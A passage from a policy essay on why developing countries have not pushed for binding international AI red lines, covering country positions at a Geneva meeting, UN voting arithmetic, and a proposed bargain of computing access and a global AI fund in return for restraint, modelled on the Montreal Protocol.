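Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are harder to reconcile with red lines. A university in Zambia can run one without paying a foreign company for each use. In Geneva, Zambia called for more open models on behalf of a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity. But users can remove an open model's safeguards. A strict ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons would therefore end open release above some level of capability, and the countries that rely most on open models would lose the most.

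### Opposition, indifference and a different order

Developing countries have often led campaigns for prohibitions. Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. African governments thought the global rules on hazardous waste were too weak, and in 1991 they adopted their own ban on importing it. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013. Ten years later, more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty on these weapons.

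The UN vote on autonomous weapons in October 2026 shows how broad this support is. Only 30 of the UN's 193 members did not vote in favour, so at least 100 members of the Group of 77 must have voted yes, even if all 30 belonged to it. These governments don't object to prohibition as such, but they may find this one easy to support because few of them make such weapons and many could face them in a war. They hope to gain much more from general-purpose AI than from these weapons.

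Developing countries' positions also vary too much to treat these countries as a bloc. The table is based mainly on the speeches in Geneva, and its last column is a rough judgement.

| Country | Position | Attitude to binding red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Eswatini | Enforceable rules, and no AI that determines its "own growth path" outside human authority | Supportive |
| Algeria | A just and responsible global agreement | Supportive in general terms |
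| Bahrain | Leading early work towards a study of a global AI treaty | Interested |
| Kenya | Affordable compute and a "common baseline for safety" | Open, but access comes first |
| Indonesia | Capacity before compliance | Not yet |
| Cambodia | Governance that enables AI's potential instead of constraining it | Wary |
| India | Human oversight and prevention of misuse, after closing capacity gaps | Wary; voted against a 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons |
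| Paraguay | Voted with the United States against the members of the UN's scientific panel | Probably opposed |

Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, came close to endorsing one of the Global Call's example red lines, a ban on systems that improve themselves without authorisation. Saudi Arabia told the same meeting that it was aiming for 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, and it may soon have more in common with the leading AI powers than with Eswatini.

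Many other governments have no visible position. Bogantes cited an estimate from the UN's scientific panel that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no meaningful part in the main discussions of AI governance. In its strategy, the African Union blames this partly on a shortage of experts and on travel costs, since rich countries host most of the meetings. A ministry with two people working on AI will probably assign them to a national strategy before a treaty on self-replication, and from outside its silence looks like indifference.

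Campaigners in the same regions gave red lines a higher priority than most of their governments did, though few of those governments opposed red lines outright. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, told the UN in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that agreed definitions of red lines would be a "critical outcome" of the Geneva meeting.

### Could they have outvoted the great powers?

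Developing countries can open treaty talks against the wishes of richer ones. In November 2023, African governments asked a General Assembly committee to start work on a UN tax convention. The committee agreed by 125 votes to 48, with the United States and the EU's members voting against. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and the other countries continued them.

Developing countries had enough votes in the General Assembly to mandate negotiations on AI red lines, as they had done on tax. The two-thirds majority needed for important questions is at most 129 votes, slightly fewer than the Group of 77 has. But no group of developing countries wanted AI red lines as strongly as African governments had wanted new tax rules, which they had sought for years because they were losing revenue under the old ones. Nobody put a mandate for negotiations on red lines to a vote.

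Many developing countries also hope to get AI technology from the United States and China, the two countries that limits on frontier AI would affect most. Some have signed up to China's proposed AI organisation. Tanner and colleagues report that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and minerals, in June 2026. A government has little reason to lead a vote against the sponsor of a group it joined two weeks earlier.

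If developing countries had prioritized red lines, they could probably have secured a negotiating mandate or a political resolution by the end of 2026, but they could not have bound the American and Chinese companies that build frontier AI. Their priorities therefore help explain why negotiations never began, but not why the leading powers have accepted no limits.

### Access in return for restraint

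The Montreal Protocol is a better model for a bargain than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out because substitutes for CFCs were expensive. In 1990, the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs and gave rich and poor countries the same number of seats on its board. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

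A similar agreement on AI would need to apply the same prohibitions to all countries, including those leading in AI. Members would register their large groups of chips and admit inspectors. In return, poorer members would get computing power, training, a share in running the fund, and enough experts to test models in their own languages. Some of this spending would also support verification, because the same experts would help carry it out.

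Guterres asked in New Delhi for a global AI fund of $3 billion, an idea that Pakistan and Zimbabwe backed in Geneva. At about $31,000 for each H100-equivalent, that would buy roughly

$3 billion / $31,000 ≈ 97,000 chips

with nothing left for electricity, buildings or staff. This would be very useful to researchers, but it is only 0.4% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. It would not make any recipient a rival to the leading developers, which should make it easier for them to accept.

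Donors and recipients would probably disagree about where to put the chips. Donors would prefer to offer remote access to monitored data centres, because they could then cut off a country that broke the rules. Recipients would dislike remote access for the same reason. In Geneva, the Maldives asked for local capability "rather than permanent dependency".

The IAEA dealt with a similar problem over reactor fuel by setting up a reserve of uranium in Kazakhstan, which since 2019 has been available to members whose normal supply breaks down. An international reserve of computing power could work the same way, with rules that let only the treaty's own governing body suspend a member. Some developing countries opposed the fuel reserve at first because they feared it would weaken their right to produce their own fuel, so an AI version would have to leave members free to build their own data centres.

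Experts have started to look for common ground on restricting AI. FES Geneva, the local office of a German political foundation, describes a meeting on a possible global compact on extreme AI risks, where researchers launched a study comparing India, Brazil and South Africa with the leading powers. No government has offered to pay for a deal that combines such a compact with access to AI. Canada, Norway and the EU could together afford $3 billion, and offering that much in Geneva would have given Indonesia and Kenya a reason to discuss prohibitions in July.
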